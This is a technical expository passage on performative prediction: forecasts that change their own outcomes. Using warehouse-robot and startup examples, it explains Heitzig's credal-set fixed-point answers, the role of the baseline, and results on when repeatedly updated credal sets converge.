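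For the warehouse robot, the planner would become part of the Scaffold. The Predictor would predict how many parcels would arrive on time if the robot used a given estimate or the designers made a given edit, and the planner would act on these predictions. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of goal-directed Scaffolds to future work. Their check also relies on the assumption that withholding a forecast is the safe option. But a robot without an estimate still acts, so designers would have to give it a safe default action.

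A robot that updates its estimator every day on the results of its own choices would break the rule against feedback. To follow the rule, its designers would have to freeze the estimator during use and later train a new one on the enlarged records. This is still repeated retraining, but if the records include the estimate that the robot used each time, the next Predictor can learn how results depend on estimates instead of fitting only the latest average.

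### Reporting a set instead of a number

Heitzig proposes removing the choice among fixed points rather than auditing it. The forecaster would report a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single probability. He doesn't try to prevent the forecast from influencing people, because they consult a forecaster wanting the answer to influence them.

His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how hard everyone works and how much money the startup raises. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if given, although 0.8 is unstable. The forecaster's choice among them is therefore also a choice about how likely the startup is to succeed.

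Requiring the result of announcing a set to lie in that set isn't enough to determine a single answer. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets this condition. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} also meet it, but they share no elements, so there is no single smallest set to choose.

Heitzig uses a stricter condition. Let f(C) be the probability of success if the forecaster reports the set C. For a single number, f({v}) = g(v). For the empty set, f(∅) is the baseline, the probability of success if the forecaster declines to answer. A reader who receives C may settle on any part of it, so the operator F collects the results of all the parts:

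F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}

The answer C is self-consistent if F(C) = C. This means that whichever part of C the reader adopts, the result is in C, and every value in C is the result of adopting some part of it.

If A is contained in B, every subset of A is also a subset of B, so F(A) is contained in F(B). The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a function with this property has a smallest fixed point. The proof uses sealed sets, which are sets C such that F(C) is contained in C.

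1. The range from 0 to 1 is sealed, so there is at least one sealed set. Let M be the set of numbers that belong to every sealed set.
2. M is contained in each sealed set C, so F(M) is contained in F(C), which is contained in C. Since this is true for every sealed set, F(M) is contained in M. M is therefore sealed.
3. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) is contained in F(M), so F(M) is sealed too. M is contained in every sealed set, so it is contained in F(M).
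4. Steps 2 and 3 together give F(M) = M. Every other fixed point is also sealed and therefore contains M.

M always includes the baseline, so it is never empty. If the report has no influence, M contains only the one correct probability.

The theorem doesn't require continuity, so it gives an answer even for the edit with a cutoff. Suppose the designers react to the midpoint of the reported set and favor speed if they receive no report, which makes the baseline 0.8. A report of 0.8 leads to 0.2, a report of 0.2 leads to 0.8, and a report of both, with a midpoint of 0.5, leads to 0.8. The smallest self-consistent answer is {0.2, 0.8}. It is correct, but a planner learns from it only that the designers will make one edit or the other.

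In Heitzig's numerical version of the startup, the founder reacts to the midpoint of the reported range, and a wide range moves the result toward the baseline of 0.4. The smallest self-consistent set consists of the range from 0.10 to about 0.26 and scattered points above it. It contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

Scattered answers are awkward to report, so Heitzig also gives a rule for intervals. It applies if g is continuous and never decreases, and if the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to the single numbers in it. The forecaster applies g repeatedly, starting at the baseline, and reports the interval from the baseline to the limit.

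In the warehouse, the baseline is 0.7. Applying g to it repeatedly gives 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.4, so the answer is the interval from 0.4 to 0.7. Whichever number in this interval the planner uses, between 40% and 55% of parcels arrive on time. Values above 0.55 are in the answer only because the answer has to include the baseline and can't have gaps.

### What the baseline decides

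The interval rule doesn't favor good outcomes. Suppose the startup met the rule's conditions. With a baseline of 0.79, just below the unstable forecast of 0.8, repeated forecasts would fall toward 0.1, and the answer would be the interval from 0.1 to 0.79. With a baseline of 0.81, the answer would be 0.81 to 0.9. A small change in what happens without a forecast determines which stable forecast the answer includes.

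Heitzig argues that the other self-consistent numbers can be left out because a reader who starts at the baseline won't reach them. Choosing the stable forecast nearest the baseline would fail. With a baseline of 0.6, the nearest is 0.9, but a report of 0.6 leads to about 0.54, outside the interval from 0.6 to 0.9. He also offers a wider version that includes the baseline and every self-consistent number, which for the startup gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.9. He acknowledges that choosing between the two versions is a real modeling decision.

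The forecaster therefore has no choice to make, but its designers choose what the warehouse robot does without an estimate, and this sets the baseline. If they had programmed the robot never to reserve the bay without an estimate, the baseline would be 0.2 and the answer would be the interval from 0.2 to 0.4, which overlaps the earlier answer only at 0.4.

Designers also choose the lattice, which is the family of sets that the forecaster may report. Suppose the baseline is 0.7, the designers allow any closed set (one that includes its own limits), and the planner always uses the highest number it receives. The smallest set the forecaster can give as an answer then contains 0.7, 0.55, 0.475 and so on, along with their limit, 0.4, but none of the numbers in between.

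Someone also has to estimate f for every set the forecaster could report, although outcomes test only the set it does report. Heitzig suggests that the Scientist AI's Predictor could supply these estimates while the Scaffold searches for the smallest fixed point. Training would then reward only accuracy, provided no gradient passes through the search. The Scaffold could also compare the upper end of a set of harm estimates with its limit, which would make it more cautious when the estimates are ambiguous.

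A set is harder to use when the estimator drives action, because the planner has to compare routes. With an interval from 0.4 to 0.7, a cautious planner that uses the lower end gets a result of 0.4, and a bold planner that uses the upper end gets 0.55. Both results are in the interval, but the planner now makes the choice instead of the estimator. If the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the planner can pick its number to produce a particular result. Designers can prevent this by fixing the planner's rule in advance, but the robot then acts on a single number again.

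### When repeated updates of a set settle

Training keeps changing the estimator, so designers also need to know whether a reported set will settle. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (Caprio, Chau and Muandet, 2025) studies what happens when an update rule is applied repeatedly to a credal set. For a single yes-or-no event, the paper's credal sets are closed intervals. The distance between two intervals is the difference between their lower ends or between their upper ends, whichever is larger.

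If the possible outcomes form a compact space and the update rule is continuous, at least one set stays the same when updated. If the rule also brings any two different sets closer together, there is exactly one such set. Repeated updates converge to it from any starting set under a stronger condition, that each update shrinks the distance between two different sets by at least a positive amount that depends only on that distance. For example, multiplying every distance by at most 0.9 would be enough.

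Caprio and colleagues show why continuity matters by constructing a rule with a cutoff. In one version, the rule moves an interval up by 0.1 if its upper end is below 0.9, and down by 0.1 otherwise. An interval from 0.2 to 0.5 climbs until its upper end reaches 0.9. The upper end then alternates between 0.8 and 0.9 forever.

In the warehouse, a simple update applies g to both ends of the interval. The interval from 0 to 1 becomes 0.2 to 0.7, then 0.3 to 0.55, and eventually shrinks to the single number 0.4. Ordinary retraining finds the same number, so reporting a set makes no difference in the long run. If the update also includes the baseline of 0.7 in the set each time and fills any gap, the interval converges to 0.4 to 0.7, which is also the interval rule's answer.

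The convergence theorem doesn't cover the startup, because it requires the update to bring forecasts closer together, and g leaves the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 where they are. Sets are most useful when there are several self-consistent forecasts, but an update that preserves those forecasts can't meet the theorem's condition.

The theorem also assumes that the update rule stays the same. Caprio and colleagues apply the theorem to a form of Bayesian learning for neural networks and find conditions under which the sets converge if the same evidence arrives every time. They concede that evidence seldom repeats like this in practice.

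Designers may change the rule too. Suppose they alternate between two edits to the robot, one that leads to an on-time rate of 0.2 + 0.5v and one that leads to 0.4 + 0.5v. Retraining would settle at 0.4 with only the first edit and at 0.8 with only the second. When the edits alternate, the estimate v ends up alternating between about 0.53 and 0.67.

Caprio and colleagues note that when the rules change, one has to check in each case whether the sets converge. If they do, and some further conditions hold, an inner and an outer set bound their limit. The outer set comes from a rule that keeps every value any of the edits could produce. For the two edits here, that rule settles on the interval from 0.4 to 0.8. An estimate that starts in this interval stays in it, whatever the order of the edits.
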